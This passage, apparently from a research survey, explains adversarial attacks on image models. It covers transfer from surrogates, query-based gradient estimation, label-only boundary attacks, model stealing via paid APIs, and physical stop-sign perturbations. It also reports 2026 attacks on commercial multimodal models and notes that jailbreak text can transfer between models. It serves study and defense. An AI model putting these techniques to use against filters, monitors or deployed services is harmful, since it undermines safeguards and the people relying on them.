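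Papernot and colleagues measured the similarity directly. For each of 10,000 test digits, they computed the sign of the gradient at every pixel for both the surrogate and the target, then tested whether the two sets of signs were independent. A pair of random sign patterns scored 596 on this test, while the surrogates scored between 61,403 and 88,813, so the signs were certainly related. They agreed most often in the middle of the picture, where the digit is. But a higher score did not mean that attacks transferred better, since the surrogate with the lowest score produced the attacks that transferred best.

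The linear account fits bigger networks less well. When Liu and colleagues compared their ImageNet models, they found that the gradients of different models were orthogonal (at right angles), as unrelated directions would be. But the models shared the position of their decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible pictures where the label changes. If two models have a boundary in roughly the same place, a picture that crosses it in one model will often cross it in the other, even if the quickest way there differs between the models.

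Directions that look nearly unrelated can also have enough in common for an attack to transfer. In the toy classifier, the angle between the target's weights and those of the 60% surrogate is about 78 degrees, which is close to a right angle. An attack built on the surrogate still keeps a fifth of the effect, because small agreements add up over 10,000 pixels.

Neither account explains why the boundaries line up. One proposal is that the models pick up the same features of the data. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists this idea, under the name "robust and non-robust features," among the leading explanations. Photographs of cats contain many patterns that help to predict the label "cat." Some are robust, such as the shape of the ears, and others are so faint that a small change to the pixels can erase or imitate them. Networks trained on similar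 photographs will probably learn many of the same faint patterns, whatever their design, so an attacker who imitates a pattern to fool one network can also fool others that learned it.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two common surrogates, the models used to build attacks, with two open models that accept both images and text. The researchers passed 1,000 captioned photographs through each network and compared which ones it placed close together internally. In the later layers, the surrogates and the other models arranged the photographs similarly, and the match was often closer a few layers before the last than at the last layer itself. Earlier attacks had used only the last layer. The researchers' attack targeted the whole group of late layers and beat six earlier attacks on all ten of the leading commercial models they tried. It also included other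 improvements, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the shared layers. The researchers also couldn't look inside the commercial models to check whether they arrange the photographs the same way.

### Defenses that hid the gradient

Transfer also undermined some early defenses. Gradient masking tries to stop attackers who need a model's gradient by making that gradient useless. OpenAI gave the simple example of a model that reports only its top label. Brightening one pixel slightly almost never changes the label, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the fast gradient sign method doesn't work. But hiding the gradient doesn't change which pictures fool the model, and an attacker can find them with a surrogate that has an ordinary gradient.

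Papernot and colleagues tested transferred attacks on the two defenses with the best experimental record at the time. Defensive distillation trains a network so that its output barely changes near the training examples. It blocked the fast gradient sign method when they computed the perturbation on the defended network, but the attack succeeded at every setting of the defense when they used an undefended surrogate instead.

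The other defense, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data while the model learns. How well it held up depended on the size of the perturbations in training:

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Success using the target's gradient | Success using a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
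| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the top two rows the outsider did better than the insider, though an insider could do as well by training a surrogate too. An engineer who tested this defense only with the model's own gradient would have thought it about four times as good as it was at ε = 0.3. The third row is the exception. Training on perturbations of 0.3 stopped a transferred attack of the same size, presumably because it moved the boundary away from the digits instead of just flattening the slope around them.

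The timing of adversarial examples in training also mattered. Google's service didn't let customers generate them at every training step, so the researchers added large batches infrequently. The resulting model got 100% of the transferred examples wrong.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that several later defenses resisted transferred examples even though they failed against attackers with white-box access. The paper set out to break these defenses with perturbations that transfer better. A defense that has resisted only existing transfer attacks may fail against later ones.

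### Closed multimodal models in 2026

The commercial multimodal models of 2026, which accept images as well as text, are far larger than anything Liu and colleagues tested, and the companies that sell them keep the parameters secret. Attackers usually download several surrogates instead of training one. They favor versions of CLIP, an open model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content, and closed multimodal models need something similar to use pictures at all.

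The usual attack starts with two unrelated pictures, such as a panda and a dog. The attacker alters the panda picture, within a fixed limit per pixel, until the open encoders give it nearly the same numbers as the dog picture. The attacker then sends the altered picture to the closed model and asks for a description. If the attack has transferred, the model describes a dog. This targeted attack is more demanding than making a classifier pick a chosen label from a list of 1,000.

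*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) reported success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Older attacks had managed at most 20% on the Claude model. The new attack made its pictures without querying any of the three models. It used 100 pairs of pictures for each model and changed each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255, about a fifth of the limit in the MetaMind attack. (At 16 steps, a surrogate for the toy classifier would need the right sign for only a little over 53% of the weights.) Along with eight image encoders, the attack used an open multimodal model to find which parts of each picture that model's descriptions depended on, and concentrated the changes there.

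With 100 pairs, the rate for Claude could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 73%. The definition of success is also lenient. A language model compared the description of the altered picture with a description of the one it was meant to imitate, and a similarity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough. Three people checked the answers independently and came to almost the same totals, 92%, 79% and 62%, so the descriptions usually resembled the intended picture, but they often missed details. The researchers had assigned three keywords to each intended picture, and only 19%, 16% and 10% of the descriptions contained or implied all three.

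"Without querying" needs a small qualification too. The zero counts queries made to construct each picture, but the researchers chose some of the method's settings after comparing results on these same commercial models. Someone who downloads the finished method would benefit from those comparisons without having to make any. In any case, queries added little. A version of the attack that sent the target 121 queries per picture raised the rates to 97%, 85% and 70%. (Other attacks rely on queries alone and need no surrogate.)

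Newer models are not reliably safer. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also used 100 pairs and a limit of 16 steps. Its attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two more surrogates raised these figures to 73%, 75% and 99%. The largest of the three studies, by Nie and colleagues, used 1,000 pairs and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5, and had an average success rate of 77.1% across ten commercial models. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

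Rates from different studies are hard to compare. M-Attack, an older attack that all three studies used as a baseline, succeeded 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the October study. Nie and colleagues measured 42.8% for it on a model they call Claude 4.6, even though their threshold was stricter. Different surrogates may explain some of the gap, because the choice of surrogate can greatly change the success rate. When Zhao and colleagues attacked the older Claude 3.7, they succeeded 6% of the time with two CLIP encoders that divide a picture into squares 14 pixels wide, and 70% of the time with two encoders that use squares 32 pixels wide. On GPT-4o, the first pair worked better. An outsider who tested only one pair on one model could have badly underestimated or overestimated how well attacks transfer.

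Attacks on language models' safeguards also transfer, but not reliably. Text optimized to get past the safeguards of open models sometimes gets past those of closed ones.

Transfer still fails most clearly when the perturbation must be very small. With a limit of 4 steps out of 255, no attack that Zhao and colleagues tried succeeded more than 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models. At 8 steps, their own attack succeeded 44% to 51% of the time. In the October study, no method got above 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 8 steps, not even the version that queried the model, although Nie and colleagues reached 40% on Claude 4.6 at the same limit. Blurring helps the defender somewhat. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy averaged neighboring pixels before passing 50 altered pictures to GPT-5, the success rate fell from 94% to 56%. JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded pictures, left it at 90%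 or more.

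## How much can an attacker learn by querying a model?

An attacker who can only send inputs and read the outputs can usually learn enough to fool a model, and can copy some simple models exactly. In 2017, fooling a large image classifier took hundreds of thousands or even millions of queries per image. By 2019, about a thousand were sometimes enough.

The idea is much older. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) objected that earlier work on evading spam filters had assumed the attacker knew the filter perfectly. Their attacker instead has one spam message the filter blocks, one legitimate message it lets through, and a test account behind the same filter.

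The filters were linear. Each word had a weight, and a message was spam if its weights added up to more than a threshold. To find a word with a nonzero weight, the attacker turns the spam into the legitimate message one word at a time until the filter's answer changes. The last word swapped must have a nonzero weight. The attacker then works back from the legitimate message toward the spam, undoing one difference at a time and keeping each step that the filter still lets through, and also tries replacing two changes with a single different one. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message never has more than twice the minimum number of changed words.

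They also proved that determining whether a given word affects such a filter at all is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. So an attacker can disguise a message with almost as few changes as possible without learning everything about the filter.

Lowd and Meek tested the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labeled, simulating the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list. With a list of 23,000 English words, the median attack took 261,000 queries on one filter and 119,000 on the other. With lists of 1,000 words, it took between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, and disguising a message required changing only a few more words. In 16% of the runs on one filter and 28% on the other, the attacker never found a first word that mattered, though Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could avoid this problem by also changing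 the subject line. They had designed the procedure to be easy to analyze, and expected that someone who knew about spam could succeed with far fewer queries.

### Copying a model through a paid service

By 2016, Amazon, Google and smaller companies let customers upload data, train a model on it and query the model for a fee. Some also let customers charge other people for predictions. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that someone who could buy predictions could often copy the model.

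The simplest case is logistic regression, the linear classifier that Amazon used. A model that separates two classes and has d inputs has d weights, w, and one constant, β. It reports the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The attacker knows the input x and sees p. Since ln(p / (1 − p)) equals w·x + β, each answer gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them. Models with more classes need proportionally more queries.

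Tramèr and his coauthors copied four models this way that they had trained in their own Amazon accounts, using between 278 and 1,485 queries each. Each copy cost between $0.03 and $0.15, took no more than two and a half minutes, and agreed with the original on every input tested. They also used 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no questions, from a company called BigML. Copying that model would have saved money for anyone who expected to buy more than 1,150 predictions.

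An attacker who copies a model exactly has its parameters and can use them directly in the fast gradient sign formula. Anyone with black-box access to these models could therefore gain white-box access for a few cents.

Neural networks were harder to copy. The researchers used only the labels returned by small networks to train copies that agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs. This took an average of 108,200 queries per network, and the researchers doubted that copying a network this way would save anyone money.

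### Estimating the gradient from scores

Fooling a network on one picture doesn't require a copy of the network. The attacker only needs to know which way to change that picture, and can find out by changing it slightly and seeing how the score moves. This method is called finite differences:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ [F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here F is the score the attacker wants to change, xᵢ is one of the values that make up the picture, and h·eᵢ is a small change to that value alone. Two queries give an estimate of one entry of the gradient. A color picture of 299 by 299 pixels has three values per pixel, or 268,203 in all, so estimating the whole gradient takes 536,406 queries.

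Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated this figure and concluded that the plain method was impractical. A large network takes tens of milliseconds to process a query, so one estimate would take hours, and an attack can need hundreds of estimates. Their attack updated 128 values at a time instead of all of them. It also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, then enlarged it to fit the picture.

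They tested it on Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, using 150 photographs and counting any wrong label as a success. The attack succeeded 88.9% of the time within 384,000 queries, or about 20 minutes per picture. Its perturbations were about three times the size of those from a white-box attack but still hard to see. Getting a chosen label took far more queries. The researchers picked a photograph of a bagel on which the first attack had failed, and needed about 3.9 million queries to get it labeled "grand piano".

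A cheaper method changes every value at once, in a random direction, and sees whether the score rises or falls. The attacker repeats this with n random directions, u₁ to uₙ, and adds them up, giving more weight to those that moved the score most:

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Here σ is the size of the test step, and g is the estimated gradient.

The toy cat-and-dog classifier shows why this helps. It has 10,000 weights, so finite differences take 20,000 queries and get every sign right. With 100 random directions, which take 200 queries, the attacker gets the right sign for only about 54% of the pixels. That still produces 8% of the white-box effect, and changing each pixel by about 0.05 is enough to make the classifier label the dog a cat. If the attacker chose the signs at random, the change would have to be about 0.4. With 5,000 queries, about 69% of the signs are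 right, and a change of just over 0.01 is enough.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Inception-v3 by using random directions to estimate the gradient. They spent only 50 queries on each estimate, took a small step and estimated again. On a linear model with 268,203 inputs, an estimate that rough would get about 50.4% of the signs right, but the steps add up and the errors partly cancel. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps, and 99.2% of the attacks produced a wrong label chosen in advance. No value in the picture changed by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 on a scale from 0 to 255.

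### Google and Clarifai

Commercial services usually give an attacker less information. Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels pictures, returned a list of labels that varied in length, with scores that didn't add up to 1, and Google didn't publish the full set of labels. An attacker who wants a picture of skiers labeled "dog" can't raise the score for "dog" if that label isn't on the list.

Ilyas and his coauthors therefore started from a photograph of a dog. They gradually blended in the picture of the skiers, keeping "dog" on the list and using the estimated gradient to push the score for "dog" back up. The final picture looked like the skiers, but Google's top label was "dog", with a score of 91%. They published one such picture, with changes of up to 25.5 steps out of 255. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimated that producing it had taken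 about 20,000 queries.

*Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) described its attack on Google's service as the first targeted attack on a commercial machine learning system. Liu and colleagues had carried out a targeted attack on Clarifai, another commercial system, a year earlier, using surrogate models instead of queries to craft their examples. The 2018 version of the paper claimed only the first targeted attack on Google's service, and noted that just 18% of Liu and colleagues' targeted examples had worked on Clarifai.

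In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues attacked two other Clarifai models, which websites could use to screen out unsuitable pictures. They saved queries by estimating the gradient for random groups of pixels instead of single ones. On the model that detects "not safe for work" pictures, they succeeded with 20 of 21 pictures, using about 200 queries and one minute per picture. The sample was small, and the researchers chose it themselves. In their example for the other model, the attack changed the result for a photograph of a white drug and a syringe from "drug", with complete confidence, to "safe", with a score of 0.67. It took 197 queries and changed pixel values by at most 16 steps, and a person could still see the drugs.

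Two attacks from 2019 worked without estimating a gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) picked a direction at random from a fixed set and added it to the picture or subtracted it. Their program was under 20 lines long, and they also tried it on Google Cloud Vision. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) first covered the picture with faint vertical stripes, to which image networks are especially sensitive. They then recolored randomly placed squares as strongly as the limit allowed, keeping each change that helped and using smaller squares as the attack went on. Because Square Attack never uses a gradient, a defense that hides the gradient doesn't affect it.

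### Following the boundary with labels alone

If the model returns only its top label, a small change to an ordinary picture usually doesn't change the output. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem by starting from a picture that the model already gives a label other than the original picture's. An untargeted attack can start from random noise, while a targeted attack starts from a real picture of the class the attacker wants the model to output.

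The attacker then moves toward the original picture while staying on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Each round starts with a random sideways step, which keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step toward the original. The attacker keeps only the steps that leave the label wrong, and adjusts the step size so that about half of the sideways steps succeed. In one example, a photograph of a Dalmatian gradually became one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only a cat, but the model still labeled it a Dalmatian.

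The Boundary Attack took much longer to shrink the perturbation as far as possible. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, it used an average of 1.2 million queries per picture, but its final perturbations were about as small as those from white-box attacks. It also worked on networks protected by defensive distillation, which had stopped the fast gradient sign method. The researchers tried it on two Clarifai models, one for brands and one for celebrities, without using the scores Clarifai provided. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

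Ilyas and his coauthors instead used labels to estimate the missing scores. For each score, they made 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture and measured the share that still got the chosen label. This multiplies the number of queries by about 50. Their median attack on Inception-v3 took 49,624 queries with the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the label alone.

Labels are much more useful right at the boundary. Suppose a picture scores exactly zero on the toy classifier. Any small change that raises the score produces "cat", and any that lowers it produces "dog", so the attacker can learn from a single label whether a random direction helps. The label doesn't show how much it helps, but the attacker still needs only about 1.6 times as many directions as with exact scores.

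*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses this idea. The attacker finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a picture with the right label and one with the wrong label, then tries 100 or more small random changes there and averages the results to estimate the gradient. The attacker takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small color pictures, the attack achieved with 1,000 queries what had taken the Boundary Attack 20,000. *ADBA* (2024) saves further queries by not locating the boundary exactly. It compares two directions at the same distance from the original, and if only one fools the model, that one is better.

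### How the number of queries fell

More recent attacks often combine queries with other tools. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogate models to prepare altered pictures and needed only 2.9 queries per picture, on average, to change Google Cloud Vision's top label. It succeeded with 91 of 100 pictures. The test was lenient because any change of top label counted, even between overlapping labels such as "skiing" and "ski".

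Song, Go and Jung (2026) allowed at most 100 queries per picture in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. In their attack, a language model suggests changes to the background, the weather or an object's material, and an image editor makes them. The target's scores then guide the next suggestions. The changes are easy to see, but the edited picture is meant to look natural.

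The table gives queries per picture. The limits are in brightness steps out of 255.

| Attack | What the target returns | Target and goal | Limit on the change | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Scores | Inception-v3, any wrong label | None; about 3 times the white-box size | Up to 384,000 |
| Brendel and colleagues, 2017 | Top label | ResNet-50, any wrong label | None; ends near the white-box size | 1.2 million on average |
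| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Scores | Inception-v3, chosen label | 13 | 11,550 (median) |
| Same | Top label and its score | Same | 13 | 49,624 (median) |
| Same | Top label | Same | 13 | 2.7 million (median) |
| Same | Some labels, with scores | Google Cloud Vision, "dog" | 25.5 | About 20,000, one picture |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | Scores | Clarifai, "drug" to "safe" | 16 | 197, one picture |
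| *HopSkipJumpAttack*, 2019 | Top label | ResNet-50, any wrong label | None; median change 15 | 1,000 |
| Same | Top label | ResNet-50, chosen label | None; median change 23 | 20,000 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019 | Scores | ImageNet networks, any wrong label | Fixed limit per value | 1.8 to 3 times fewer than the best earlier attack |
| *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, 2022 | Some labels, with scores | Google Cloud Vision, any other top label | 12 | 2.9 on average, plus 20 surrogates |
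| Song and colleagues, 2026 | Scores | Eight ImageNet classifiers, any wrong label | None; natural-looking edits | At most 100 |

Much of the apparent fall comes from easier goals or extra help. The fairest comparison is between the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which were tested on the same ResNet-50 pictures. After 1,000 queries, the largest change in the median untargeted perturbation was 67 steps with the Boundary Attack and 15 with HopSkipJump. After 20,000 queries, the figures were 8 and 2, a large improvement in under two years. Forcing a chosen label still took much larger changes, even with HopSkipJump, at 84 steps after 1,000 queries and 23 after 20,000.

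Very low query counts also depend on the target. Song and his coauthors tested MCGAttack, an older attack that is prepared in advance on surrogate models. It fooled ResNet-50 on 83% of the images and needed about 4 queries when it succeeded. On two newer designs, Swin and MambaVision, it succeeded on 24% and 21% of the images and needed more than 30 queries on average when it did. The new attack had the highest success rate on all eight classifiers.

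### Fees, limits and hidden scores

A company that sells predictions can charge for queries or limit how many a customer sends. Ilyas and his coauthors reported that Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. Tramèr and his coauthors found that Amazon took about a tenth of a second to answer each query. The table applies both figures to some of the query counts above to show roughly how much these measures can hinder an attacker. Its last column assumes a strict limit of 1,000 queries a day.

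| Queries | Fee | Time at 10 per second | Time at 1,000 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Free | 20 seconds | Same day |
| 11,550 | $22 | 19 minutes | 12 days |
| 384,000 | $916 | 11 hours | 1 year |
| 2.7 million | $6,474 | 3 days | 7 years |

Query fees and limits would have been a serious obstacle to the attacks of 2017, especially for someone who wanted to alter many pictures, but they do little against an attack that needs 200 queries. A strict daily limit works better than a fee, but an attacker can open more accounts, and the limit may also block honest customers who need thousands of predictions a day.

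The attacker may not have to query the victim at all. Bhagoji and his coauthors pointed out that many businesses use the same model from the same provider, so an attacker can sign up as an ordinary customer, prepare a picture that fools the model and use it against any of the provider's other customers. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) made a similar point about an attacker who buys or rents the same kind of car as the target. If the model runs inside the car and the attacker can feed it pictures directly, the manufacturer can't charge for each query.

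Hiding the scores makes attacks harder, and rounding them is the mildest way to hide them. In the toy classifier, changing one pixel by 0.01 moves the score by 0.0001, which disappears if the model reports two decimal places. When Bhagoji and his coauthors rounded scores to two decimals, none of their gradient-estimation attacks succeeded more than 28% of the time, though the best had succeeded close to 100% of the time without rounding. But they didn't adjust the attacks to the rounding. An attacker could take larger test steps, or change all the pixels at once, which moves the toy score by about 0.01. For copying models, Tramèr and his coauthors found that rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only labels.

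Removing the scores altogether meant that copying a model took up to 100 times as many queries. For simple linear models, an average of 827 queries was still enough to produce a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of inputs. Hiding the scores also gave image classifiers less protection against being fooled as label-only attacks improved. Ilyas and his coauthors needed 2.7 million queries in 2018. A year later, HopSkipJump needed far fewer, at least when the attacker would accept any wrong label. Hiding the scores also makes the model less useful to honest customers, who may want to know its confidence.

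### Watching for suspicious queries

A company can also look for attacks in the queries it receives. Most of the attacks described here send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture, which few ordinary customers would do. A service that stores recent pictures could check for near-copies and block the account sending them. This should work best against long attacks from a single account. The service has much less evidence when an attacker prepares the picture on surrogates and sends three versions of it, or divides the queries among many accounts.

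Attempts to copy a model look different because the inputs need not resemble one another. *PRADA* (2018), which proposes a defense against model stealing, notes that a company can protect the model file from theft but must leave the prediction service open. It also notes that the attackers in earlier work had few natural inputs and so had to make up their own. A monitor could look for inputs that don't resemble real data, but an attacker with thousands of real photographs would be harder to tell from a customer.

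All these measures leave the model's weaknesses in place. Adversarial training can remove some of them, and then queries don't help the attacker much. Bhagoji and his coauthors attacked a digit classifier trained on strong adversarial examples. Their query-based attack succeeded 11.6% of the time and a white-box attack 11.0%, compared with nearly 100% for both on an ordinary classifier. The same training worked less well on small color photographs. It reduced the query-based attack's success rate from 100% to 55%, but also reduced the model's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92% to 79%.

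## Do attacks survive cameras, distance and finished products?

Attacks can survive a camera and a changing distance if the attacker allows for both when computing the perturbation. A group of researchers doubted this in July 2017. By December, other researchers and then most of the original group had shown that it could be done. Commercial cars have been much harder to fool than research models. In a 2025 test on four car models, 2 of 30 combinations of attack and target worked.

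An attacker who alters an object instead of a digital picture can't control the exact pixels that reach the model. Suppose the 10,000 weights in the toy cat-and-dog classifier have random signs, and a slight camera movement shifts the whole picture one pixel to the left. Each change of 0.01 is now multiplied by the neighboring pixel's weight, which has the right sign only half of the time. The score moves by about 0.01 instead of 1.0, which is no better than the attacker would do by choosing the direction of each change at random.

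### Photographs of printouts

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that printing and photographing altered pictures barely weakened one attack, the fast gradient sign method. They printed the pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception-v3, a classifier whose parameters they knew. With changes of up to 16 brightness steps out of 255, the classifier's accuracy was 36.3% on the altered digital files and 36.4% on the photographs of them, compared with 79.8% on photographs of the original pictures.

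A subtler attack fared much worse. It takes many small steps toward the label with the lowest predicted probability. It cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. The researchers thought its finer patterns were more likely to get lost in printing and photography.

The test conditions favored the attacker. The researchers pointed the phone almost straight at the page, in normal indoor light. Codes printed in the corners let their software straighten each photograph and cut out the pictures, which removed most of the effect of distance and angle. However, the researchers had not adapted the perturbations for a camera, and they expected later attacks to do better by accounting for the camera when computing them.

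### "NO Need to Worry"

On July 12, 2017, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that the results of earlier physical tests did not carry over to cars. Those tests had kept the camera close and taken only one photograph of each object. The same was true of a 2016 attack on face recognition by Sharif and colleagues, who printed eyeglass frames that made the system mistake the wearer for somebody else. By contrast, a car's camera records a stop sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches.

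The researchers took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car window and used 100 of them to attack YOLO, a widely used object detector. They cropped the signs, altered each one in three ways, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. Because the prints were smaller than real signs, these distances corresponded to a few meters on the road. The table gives the share of printed signs that YOLO detected.

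| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered with the fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Altered with many small steps of the same kind | 29% | 27% |
| Altered with Szegedy and colleagues' search for a small change | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 meters YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so an attack meant to hide signs couldn't show much effect. In the original roadside photographs, where many of the signs were far away, YOLO found only 30%. The researchers concluded that distance destroys the attack, because at 1.5 meters YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. At 0.5 meters, where YOLO worked better, the second attack cut detections by more than half. Ian Goodfellow told Quartz that the altered signs "do clearly interfere" with the detector.

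The researchers also altered 30 signs to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, and these alterations reduced the detector's performance more from farther away. With the fast gradient sign method, the detection rate at 0.5 meters was 47% for altered signs and 67% for unaltered ones. At 1.5 meters, the rates were 7% and 30%. The researchers thought the patterns made for the classifier were easier for a camera to pick up at a distance because they were coarser.

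The attack on the detector was weak. To make YOLO find nothing, the researchers pushed its entire output toward zero, including each box's position and size. They admitted that much of the effort went into things unrelated to recognizing a stop sign. They allowed very large changes (51 steps out of 255 for the fast gradient sign method), but none of their three methods accounted for distance or angle.

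They also attached printed signs to an actual stop sign and drove a Lincoln toward it several times, with a camera on the windshield and YOLO processing two frames a second. YOLO misidentified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. It rarely made mistakes on the other signs.

One of their arguments doesn't depend on these numbers. A car's camera records the same sign many times as the car approaches the intersection, so an attack that works from only one spot isn't much use. Even a simple majority vote over recent frames would usually correct the error. An attacker therefore needs a pattern that works from most of the positions the car will pass through.

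They called it an important question whether such a pattern could exist. If it couldn't, they saw "a good prospect" that adversarial examples would turn out to be a curiosity. This was much more cautious than the paper's title. David Forsyth, one of the four, told Quartz that the right conclusion was "more research is needed."

### Averaging over many views

OpenAI replied on July 17, five days later, with Athalye's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017). Athalye first confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Inception-v3 labeled an altered photograph of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the photograph by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". Athalye then made altered cat photographs that kept their wrong label when enlarged, rotated or moved.

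The method, which Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called expectation over transformation, looks for the picture that does best *on average* over many views:

maximize E_{t∼T} [ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ] over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one and ŷ is the label the attacker wants. T is a collection of transformations, such as zooms and rotations, and t is one of them, drawn at random. P is the probability the classifier assigns to ŷ for the transformed picture, and E is the average over draws of t. The last part keeps the change to each pixel within ε.

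An attacker can't compute this average exactly but can estimate it. At each step, the attacker draws a few random transformations, applies them to the current picture and computes a gradient for each. The average of these gradients shows which way to change the picture so that it does better from most views. The attacker changes the picture slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with new transformations.

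The toy classifier gives an idea of how much larger a perturbation must be to work in many positions. Suppose the picture might land in any of 25 positions, each shifted by a pixel or two, and that the unaltered dog scores −0.4 in all of them. Each pixel change may then be multiplied by any of 25 different weights. The attacker brightens the pixel if most of these weights are positive and darkens it if most are negative. In any one position, about 58% of the changes then have the right sign, so the attack keeps 16% of its full effect. A change of 0.025 per pixel (about 6 brightness steps) turns the dog into a cat in all 25 positions, compared with 0.004 for a single known position. With 100 positions, the attacker needs 0.05, or about 13 steps, because the required change grows only with the square root of the number of positions.

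Athalye and Sutskever compared three ways of making Inception-v3 label a cat "oil filter" at every zoom from 1 to 5 times, with changes of at most 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary attack worked only without zoom. An attack prepared for five fixed zoom levels worked at those five but failed in between. An attack optimized on average over random zooms worked across the whole range. They also printed their pictures and filmed them with a phone from various distances and angles, and the classifier still got them wrong.

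This answered the July question for classifiers, though not for cars. The attackers knew every parameter of the model, and the model didn't have to find the cat in a street scene. The Illinois group later pointed out that the pictures that withstood both rotation and zoom had visible flaws. The same method soon worked on solid objects. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, describes a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier classified as a rifle from most angles.

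### From classifiers to detectors

The stop-sign paper that made the news in August 2017 used a similar idea. In a revised version, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues explained that they averaged over photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles, and over artificial changes. They confined the perturbation to patches that looked like graffiti and penalized colors that a printer can't reproduce.

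To test the stickers, they filmed the sign from a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour, and checked every tenth frame. One classifier classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of these frames. A second, which they attacked with its own set of stickers, made the intended error in 87.5%. Distance and angle evidently did not protect the classifiers. However, the researchers had cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, and a car would have to do this automatically.

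In October the Illinois group made this its main objection. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the videos of the altered signs through two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The difference from the classifier's results was so clear that the group saw no point in testing it for statistical significance.

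They gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool:

- Cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the stickers had never really faced either.
- The classifiers saw each sign as a picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves fewer pixels to corrupt.
- A detector draws its own box around the sign and seldom draws it accurately, so the pattern ends up in a different place in the box each time.
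- A detector also sees the surroundings of the sign, such as the pole and the street, and can use them as evidence.

They wrote that they "do not claim that detectors are necessarily immune," only that there was no evidence yet that anyone could fool one with a physical object. That was a fair description of the published work in October 2017. But their experiment was of little use for predicting future attacks, because an attacker who wanted to fool a detector would compute the stickers for a detector. The stickers they tested had been designed for two small classifiers, and the two detectors were quite different in design.

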